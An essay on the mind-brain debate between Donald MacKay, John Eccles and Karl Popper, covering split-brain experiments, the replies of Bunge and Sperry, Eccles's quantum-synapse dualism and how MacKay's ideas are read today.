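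In 1982 Donald and Valerie MacKay reported an experiment on whether the two halves of a split brain could hold a conversation. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes how the MacKays tested a well-known patient called Joe. They flashed a digit on his left, so that it reached only his right hemisphere. Joe then guessed aloud, using his left hemisphere, and his left hand answered by pointing up for a higher number or down for a lower one. If the digit was 7 and he said "four", the hand should point up. The MacKays had to train him to play, but he managed to say the right digit this way.

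As de Haan and colleagues point out, this could be two conscious agents exchanging messages, or one agent who knows the digit, finds it hard to say and uses the game to get the word out. MacKay accepted in 1985 that the halves could pursue separate and even conflicting goals and hold a form of "low-level dialogue", but he saw no sign that the highest level, which evaluates the goals themselves, had divided. He had said at Cambridge that if the halves could challenge what each other wanted and why, as two people can when they talk, there would be strong grounds for recognising two individuals.

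Joe's game was unlikely to reveal such a division. The MacKays had chosen the game and taught it to him, so both halves started with the same goal and had little reason to disagree about it. Even clear evidence of a single self would not have decided between MacKay and Eccles, since both expected one to survive the operation. Eccles thought it survived because the mind was still in touch with the left hemisphere, while MacKay thought it survived because the surgeon had left the supervisory system whole. MacKay's explanation has the advantage that surgeons and physiologists can examine the structures it relies on.

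### What split-brain research has found since

Later experiments have weakened the idea that the operation leaves two completely separate halves. According to de Haan and colleagues, patients can report, aloud or with either hand, that something has appeared anywhere in their field of view, and where. When the early patients said that they had seen nothing, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what they saw. Most patients can't compare shapes on opposite sides, but they can tell whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended. One patient's results depended heavily on the side on which a picture appeared, but not on whether the patient answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. Perception therefore seems largely divided, while the control of action remains at least partly unified.

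Researchers disagree about the reason. Connections below the cortex may carry information between the hemispheres, or each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. One hemisphere may also pick up cues from the other, such as tiny eye or face movements. The connections below the cortex would fit MacKay's view best, though fibres that carry the position of a flash of light may have nothing to do with setting goals. De Haan and colleagues, who include several leading figures on opposite sides of the argument, agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether a patient has one consciousness or two, and add that the answer may lie somewhere in between.

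Recent work has also shown how little of the corpus callosum the brain needs. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three patients whose surgeons had cut it completely with one who still had about a centimetre at the back. The tasks included counting fingers held up at the edge of vision, naming unseen objects by touch and matching a touch on one hand with the same place on the other. The researchers expected the man with the surviving centimetre to do well only on the visual tasks, because those fibres mainly connect visual areas. He did well on all the tasks, as if the structure were intact, while the other three showed the usual signs of disconnection. He was first tested almost six years after the operation, so his brain had had time to reorganise.

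This is good evidence that physical connections bring information together across the two hemispheres. Eccles could accept it, because he thought that information from the right hemisphere had to cross to the left before the mind could read it. But then the brain does this part of the combining, which leaves less for the mind to do. Bekir and colleagues tested whether their patients could integrate information, not how many conscious subjects each patient has.

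That question is still in dispute. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023) discusses patients who reach for the clothes they want with one hand while the other grabs something else. The patients describe a disobedient hand and do not report a second personality. But they report this in speech, so a second stream of experience without access to speech might go unmentioned. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, by contrast, argues that the mind only seems unified because two experiences overlie each other so closely.

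### What can a dualist reply?

MacKay's argument shows that people can believe that decisions determine actions without believing in a separate mind. It doesn't show that there is no such mind, and MacKay knew this. At Cambridge in January 1978, he said that no scientific data ruled out Eccles's view, and that he objected to it because it multiplied "entities beyond any demonstrated necessity".

Brian Josephson, the physicist who helped to edit the Cambridge volume, thought this gave simplicity too much weight. He replied that simplicity matters most when scientists already have a complete explanation of what they are studying, and that brain science was nowhere near having one. Physicists had sometimes done well to adopt a radically new assumption when they could have patched up an old theory, as with Einstein's idea that massive bodies curve space. Josephson was right that simplicity can't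 settle the matter by itself. But Einstein's theory made exact predictions that astronomers could check, while Eccles had no comparable predictions in 1977.

A dualist can also appeal to the unity of experience, as Eccles did when he argued from binding. MacKay had a partial answer. He compared the activity behind consciousness to a flame, and noted that many compass needles placed close together can swing round as a block. In such cases many parts behave as one without anything outside coordinating them. This helps explain how a person can act as one agent, but not why the person has a single experience, which Eccles couldn't explain either.

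MacKay does better against Popper's argument from World 3. In the introduction to the Cambridge volume, Ramachandran reports Popper's own observation that two computers with very different hardware can follow the same standards of logic. MacKay could explain this the same way he explains the calculator. Ramachandran adds that he sees nothing logically impossible in brains creating World 3 without World 2.

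Popper could still ask what makes a proof correct. A calculator with a faulty circuit obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does, so an engineer who traces the voltages will find a sufficient cause for the wrong answer as well as for the right one. Only someone who understands the equation can say that one answer is a mistake. MacKay would have agreed, since he held that the electrical account leaves out the mathematics, but he would have added that the person who understands the equation is embodied in a brain. This answers the claim that understanding needs a separate mind to act on the brain, though it doesn't explain how a brain comes to embody understanding.

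The most direct reply is that the physical world may not be closed. Ramachandran describes Eccles as suggesting that the mind acts on parts of the nervous system so small that quantum uncertainty can affect them. MacKay could not exclude this, and his embodiment view does not strictly require closure. *In Defence of Interactionism* (Koksvik, 2006) opens by quoting the materialist philosopher David Lewis, who called everyday dualism "a worthy opponent, daring to face empirical refutation". Lewis expected it to lose. To support dualism, physiologists would have to find cells that fire differently from what their inputs and chemistry would lead us to expect, in ways that match the person's decisions. Quantum uncertainty alone would not be enough, because chance events are not decisions. Ramachandran also objected that if uncertainty in the brain and the rules of rational thought can together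 account for human freedom, a separate mind seems to have nothing left to do.

Many people want the physical world to be open because they fear their choices would otherwise be an illusion. MacKay also argued against this fear. Suppose a scientist could work out from a man's brain that he is about to choose tea. If the man came to believe the prediction, his brain would change, because his beliefs are embodied in it, so the prediction would be based on a brain state that no longer existed. The scientist might be able to find a prediction that would come true if the man believed it. But the man would not be mistaken to reject that one either, since it depends on his accepting it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete description of the man's immediate future that he would be right to believe and wrong to reject, and that the choice is still his.

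By this argument, the man has good reason not to treat his choice as already settled while he is making it. But a scientist who doesn't tell him the prediction could still predict his choice of tea correctly every time. MacKay's account therefore won't satisfy a dualist who thinks a free person must be able to choose differently in exactly the same physical circumstances.

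## What happened to the dispute after 1978?

MacKay wrote "Selves and Brains" mainly against Popper and Eccles, but the first people to answer him agreed with him that there is no separate mind. *Neuroscience* published seven commentaries on the subject between 1977 and 1982, according to *Emergentism and the Mind/Brain Problem*, a McGill University thesis about the debate. Bunge wrote the first and MacKay the second. Later contributors included Sperry, Eccles and the psychologist Donald Hebb.

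### The quarrel with Bunge

In *Emergence and the mind*, Bunge (1977) called a property of a system emergent if none of the system's parts has it. Remembering a face is emergent because no single brain cell can do it, but weight is not, because every cell has weight. He then sorted theories of mind and brain into ten kinds, five monist and five dualist, and rejected all but emergentist materialism. He found dualism unclear, untestable and at odds with the rest of science. He also rejected the kinds of materialism that deny mental states or reduce them to the properties of cells, because they ignore what is emergent in the brain.

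MacKay complained that Bunge had dismissed the other theories too quickly. Bunge had rejected idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, "without more ado". He was almost as brief with the theory that mind and body are two aspects of a single entity, which he said nobody had yet formulated clearly. That theory was close to MacKay's own, which may explain some of MacKay's irritation. But the charge of dogmatism was only half fair, because Bunge was modest about his own theory. He called it "largely a programmatic hypothesis" that still needed detailed, preferably mathematical, theories of what the brain does.

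Bunge replied in 1979 with a letter that Norman describes as "scathing". Norman suggests that Bunge resented being called dogmatic by MacKay, who had written several openly Christian books. The journal printed a one-page answer from MacKay.

Bunge and MacKay quarrelled over manners, but their disagreement about decisions was more interesting. Bunge could easily explain how a decision moves an arm, because he thought a decision was a state of one part of the body, which can act on other parts. MacKay thought this missed the question because it left out what it is like to decide. Calling the decision emergent doesn't explain that experience, because many emergent properties, such as the stability of a bridge, involve no experience. MacKay couldn't explain it either, but he openly said that a mystery remained.

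### Sperry and the ownership of an idea

Roger Sperry joined the dispute because Popper and Eccles had cited him in support of dualism, although he had always considered himself a monist. Sperry (1980) answered them in an article whose title ends "mentalism, yes; dualism, no".

Much of the article is about who thought of what first. Sperry wrote that until 1964 he had believed, like nearly every brain scientist, that a complete account of the brain would not need to mention consciousness. That spring, while preparing a lecture on brain evolution, he came to think that mental properties emerge from brain activity and then control it. He hinted at this in September at the Vatican conference Eccles had organised. Eccles asked why we have to be conscious at all, since circuits of nerve cells could in principle explain everything people do. He added that he didn't believe this, but did not know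 "the logical answer to it".

Sperry sent him an answer the following year, and Eccles soon began attacking materialism in similar terms. By 1977 Eccles was writing that the self-conscious mind controls neural events "in agreement with Sperry". Sperry concluded that Eccles's model of how mind and brain interact was essentially his own with dualist additions. He said much the same of Popper, who had independently arrived at a similar idea in a 1965 lecture.

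Sperry's priority claim is plausible for the phrase "mental control of the brain" but much weaker for the theory behind it. Sperry and Eccles both wrote, for example, that the mind, not the neural machinery, provides the unity of experience. Sperry meant that unity belongs to the way the whole brain works, even if no single part of it is unified, while Eccles meant that a mind outside the brain provides it. Sperry acknowledged that Eccles believed in a self with a supernatural origin that survives the brain's death.

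Sperry thought dualists and monists were divided over whether conscious experience can exist apart from the brain. He said that it can't, because mental states consist of physiological processes, as cells consist of molecules. A cell does things that molecules alone can't do, but nobody thinks it needs a second, non-molecular substance to do them. Sperry saw no reason to make an exception for the step from brain processes to mind.

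Sperry explained mental control with the example of a wheel rolling downhill. Every atom in the wheel follows a looping path down the slope, whatever it would have done by itself, because it is part of something round. In the same way, he argued, a train of thought carries the firing of nerve cells along with it. His classroom example was a television set. Someone who fully understands the electronics still can't use them to explain why Mary struck John on channel 4, yet the programme determines the pattern of electrons at every moment. Sperry admitted that this comparison is limited, because television programmes come from a studio, while the brain largely makes its own.

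The wheel example shows less than Sperry wanted. A physicist who knew the position of every atom in the wheel and the forces between them would already know that it was round, and could work out the path of each atom. No further cause would be needed to move them. Sperry replied in effect that the laws governing the parts don't specify their spacing and timing, and that this arrangement matters a great deal. A list of parts does leave out their arrangement, but neurophysiologists also study how cells are connected and when they fire, so an account of the brain that includes its arrangement may still be purely physical.

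The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, one of the founders of the identity theory, responded to the whole series in 1981. Norman recommends his article for its concise analysis of Sperry's mentalism, which Norman found unclear and less influential among philosophers than Sperry's earlier work. Sperry had named Smart among the identity theorists who, he thought, were adopting the language of emergence and claiming that this was what they had meant all along. But identity theorists can use this language without giving up their view, because if a decision is a highly organised brain process, it can still have effects that no single cell has.

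### What divided Bunge, Sperry and MacKay

Sperry thought that MacKay had come round to his view. At the Vatican conference, MacKay had said that physical actions depend only on other physical actions. In 1978 he wrote that thinking determines what people do, and Sperry took this as a new recognition that consciousness has effects. Sperry said the two were now in "rather close accord".

MacKay's reply, *The Interdependence of Mind and Brain* (1980), shows that he and Sperry disagreed. He repeated that words such as "cause" should not link the mental and physical levels, which rules out Sperry's central claim that mental properties control neural events. He also had not changed his mind as much as Sperry believed. By the early 1950s he was already arguing that a complete physical account of an action leaves room for an account in terms of reasons. The disagreement was friendly, and MacKay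 worked in Sperry's laboratory in California that year.

Bunge, Sperry and MacKay would each explain differently why a thirsty woman reaches for a glass of water. Bunge would say that her thirst is a state of her brain and helps to cause the movement. Sperry would say that her thirst is a property of her brain activity as a whole, and that it governs the firing of the cells involved. MacKay would say that she reaches because she is thirsty, and also that her arm moves because certain cells fire. He would consider both statements true of the same events, but he would not say that the thirst makes the cells fire.

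No recording of the woman's brain could show which of them was right. Sperry insisted that mental forces do not disturb the brain's physiology or break its laws, so all three men would expect the same cells to fire at the same moments. They disagreed about what would count as a complete explanation. MacKay thought that a physical account could be complete in its own terms, though it would leave out what the woman could say about her thirst. Sperry denied that a neurophysiological account could be complete even as an account of why the cells fire. This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that nothing disturbs the cells, because if every cell behaves as a physiologist would expect from its inputs and chemistry, the physiologist can explain every firing.

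MacKay's position is more consistent, but his rule is hard to follow. Even the sympathetic Ludwig said he was certain his thoughts "influence" his brain's activity. Norman points out that MacKay would have objected to the word and preferred "are correlated with". But this is weaker than what MacKay wanted to say, since two things can be correlated without either determining the other. He needed a word for a connection closer than correlation but not causal, and "embodies" was the best he found.

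### Did Popper or Eccles answer?

Sperry also accused MacKay of misreading the book. He thought Popper and Eccles usually meant that the mind governs the physical workings of the brain from a higher level, as a television programme governs the electrons in the set, and seldom meant that the mind disturbs those workings.

MacKay's reading was the better one, because Popper had openly denied that the physical world is closed and Eccles had written that the mind modifies the patterns of neural events. Popper and Eccles could have settled the matter themselves. Sperry wrote his article for a book that was to include a response from them, but the book was cancelled. Eccles contributed to the series in *Neuroscience*, but Norman's account of the exchange mentions replies to MacKay only from Bunge and Sperry. No direct answer to MacKay from Popper or Eccles has come to light. Eccles's later work,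 however, leaves little doubt about what he meant by interaction.

### Eccles moves the mind to the synapse

Critics of dualism had long objected that a non-physical mind could not push on a nerve cell without adding energy to the physical world, which would violate the principle that the total energy of an isolated system stays the same. Between 1991 and 1992 Eccles worked out an answer with the German nuclear physicist Friedrich Beck. He set out the full theory in his book *How the Self Controls Its Brain* (1994).

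Beck and Eccles concentrated on the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. The end of the first cell contains tiny packets of a chemical transmitter. When an impulse arrives, a packet may fuse with the cell's outer membrane and release its contents, a process called exocytosis. In the cortical synapses that interested Eccles, most impulses release no transmitter.

Beck proposed that this element of chance comes from quantum physics. In his model, something that behaves like a very small particle has to cross an energy barrier before a packet can open. A ball without enough energy to get over a hill always rolls back, but a quantum particle in the same position has some probability of appearing on the other side, an effect physicists call tunnelling. The particle has the same energy whether it gets through or not. Beck and Eccles suggested that an intention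 briefly raises the probability of tunnelling, so the mind would affect the synapse without adding energy.

One synapse makes little difference to a brain, so the mind would have to act on many at once. Suppose that impulses reach 1,000 synapses, and that each has a probability of 0.25 of releasing transmitter. On average 250 will do so, and chance will usually keep the number within about 14 of that. If an intention raises the probability to 0.3, the average becomes 300. The extra 50 could be enough to make a cell fire that would otherwise have stayed silent. (These figures are only for illustration.)

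Eccles also proposed that the mind has a structure matching the brain's. He grouped the nerve fibres of the cortex into some 40 million bundles called dendrons, each about 0.06 millimetres across. He paired each dendron with a mental unit called a "psychon", which he took to be a single elementary experience. He proposed that psychons influence their dendrons when someone acts and are influenced by them when someone perceives.

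The theory conserves energy but conflicts with quantum physics. In quantum theory, the height and width of the barrier and the energy of the particle determine how likely the particle is to get through. A mind that changed this probability without changing any of these would break the rules physicists use to calculate it. If the mind lowered the barrier instead, it would be exerting a force, which again raises the question of where the energy comes from. The effect should also be detectable. In the example of 1,000 synapses, an average of 300 over many trials, where physics predicts 250, would be hard to attribute to chance.

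Biologists have reason to doubt that tunnelling plays the role Beck proposed. At body temperature, molecules constantly jostle one another, which can carry them over barriers without tunnelling. Beck argued that his trigger was small and fast enough for quantum effects to matter more than heat. But physiologists have since worked out much of what opens the packets. Calcium flows into the end of the cell through channels in its membrane and binds to a protein that helps the packet fuse. The channels open and close partly at random, which gives an ordinary explanation of why an impulse sometimes fails to open a packet. No experiment has shown that a person's intention changes the odds at a synapse in a way that the cell's inputs and chemistry can't explain.

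Eccles's own earlier argument creates a further difficulty for the psychons. In 1977 he had needed a single mind to unify the brain's scattered activity, but by 1994 he had divided the mind into 40 million units. He then had to explain how 40 million elementary experiences make up one person's view of a room. If psychons can combine without a further mind to read them, it is no longer clear why brain activity can't do the same.

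MacKay died in 1987, before Eccles finished the theory. It is close to what MacKay had warned against, since it places the mind in a part of the brain that physiologists did not yet fully understand. But to Eccles's credit, it also made his dualism easier to test. Casey (2009), in *Against the materialists*, a history of Eccles's collaboration with Popper, traces how Eccles used Popper's principles to justify both his scientific daring and his caution.

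### Popper's last proposal

Popper remained an interactionist until his death in 1994, but he looked for a different physical comparison. In a discussion with the Swedish researchers Ingemar Lindahl and Peter Århem, published in 1993, he suggested that the mind is like a field of force. A magnetic field has a location and a strength, depends on bodies and acts on them, but is not itself a body. Popper thought minds might have similar properties.

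This fits well with his older test of what is real, for which magnetic fields had been his model. It also makes it somewhat less strange that something without mass or solidity can move an arm. But physicists believe in magnetic fields because they have equations that predict the field's strength at each point and its effect on a compass needle. Popper offered no equations for the mind. If someone did find them, many physicists would add the new field to the list of physical things. World 1 would then be larger than anyone had thought but might still be closed.

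### Where interactionism stands

Reviewers and scientists mostly disliked *The Self and Its Brain*, though Casey argues that their response rested on a misunderstanding of what Popper and Eccles intended. Philosophers have not since adopted the book's conclusion. In a large international survey of academic philosophers in 2020, about 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and about 32 per cent towards some form of non-physicalism. On a separate question about consciousness, 22 per cent chose dualism, but they include people who believe only that experience has non-physical properties, some of whom think these properties have no effects. The proportion who believe, with Popper and Eccles, that a distinct mind acts on the brain must be smaller.

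Defenders of the view have had most success against attempts to rule it out in advance. Eugene Mills argued in *Interactionism and Physicality* (1997) that no purely conceptual argument shows that only physical things can have physical effects, and MacKay would have agreed. Mills also doubted that the scientific evidence favours materialism, though he acknowledged that most people think it does.

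Philosophers of physics have also reopened the question of energy. Alin Cucu and Brian Pitts argued in 2019 that the usual objection assumes what it sets out to prove. In modern physics, energy is conserved where the laws work the same way at all times. If a mind sometimes acted on a brain from outside, that condition would not hold in the brain while the mind was acting, and there would be no physical reason to expect energy to be conserved there. If Cucu and Pitts are right, Eccles did not need quantum physics to save interactionism from contradiction.

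He would still have needed evidence. An interactionist who accepts this reply has to expect that a brain making a decision will gain or lose a little energy that its blood supply and surroundings can't account for. Nobody has observed this, though the amounts might be far too small for present instruments to detect. Physicists have not proved causal closure either, and most philosophers who accept it do so because physiologists keep finding physical causes for what nerve cells do and have found no other kind.

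### MacKay's later readers

Few philosophers of mind now cite MacKay, although many hold similar views. Functionalism was the most popular account of consciousness in the 2020 survey, with about a third of the answers. Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does, so different kinds of hardware could in principle have the same mental state. MacKay made a similar point about messages and equations in the 1950s, before Hilary Putnam made functionalism well known. But he would not have been content with a theory that describes pain entirely by its causes and effects, because that places pain wholly in the O-story.

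MacKay's most committed readers have been Christians who want to take brain science seriously without believing in a soul that can exist apart from the body. Norman wrote his thesis to help evangelical churches with the mind-body problem, and used MacKay's ideas to think about the resurrection of the body. He also thought that the rule against causes between levels could make current arguments about whether mental properties have effects of their own less pressing. He left that case for another occasion, and it would be hard to make, because a rule against putting the question that way would not reassure a philosopher who worries that brain cells do all the causing.

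Suburo (2017), in *The Brain and the Self in the Comprehensive Realism*, applies MacKay's two stories to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In these recordings, one pattern across the scalp typically lasts for about a tenth of a second before another abruptly replaces it. The patterns differ when people think abstractly and when they picture something. Some researchers call them "atoms of thought" and hold that they make up consciousness. Suburo accepts that each pattern may go with a particular kind of thinking, but she denies that the patterns make up consciousness, because they belong to the brain-story and conscious experience belongs to the I-story. Her conclusion follows from how MacKay divided the subject, and the recordings are not evidence for or against it.

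Suburo is more persuasive about dementia. One patient explained his broken tooth by saying that his daughter had braked too hard while driving him. The story was invented, but Suburo treats it as his attempt to make sense of what had happened to him. She argues that people who have lost much of their memory and speech may still tell an I-story through gesture, movement and expression, if someone is willing to attend to it. This is good advice for carers, because a scan of a damaged brain can't replace listening to the person. But her argument does not show that a self survives however far the disease goes. On MacKay's account, brain activity embodies the I-story, so how much of the story remains in the last stages of dementia depends partly on how much of that activity the disease has spared.
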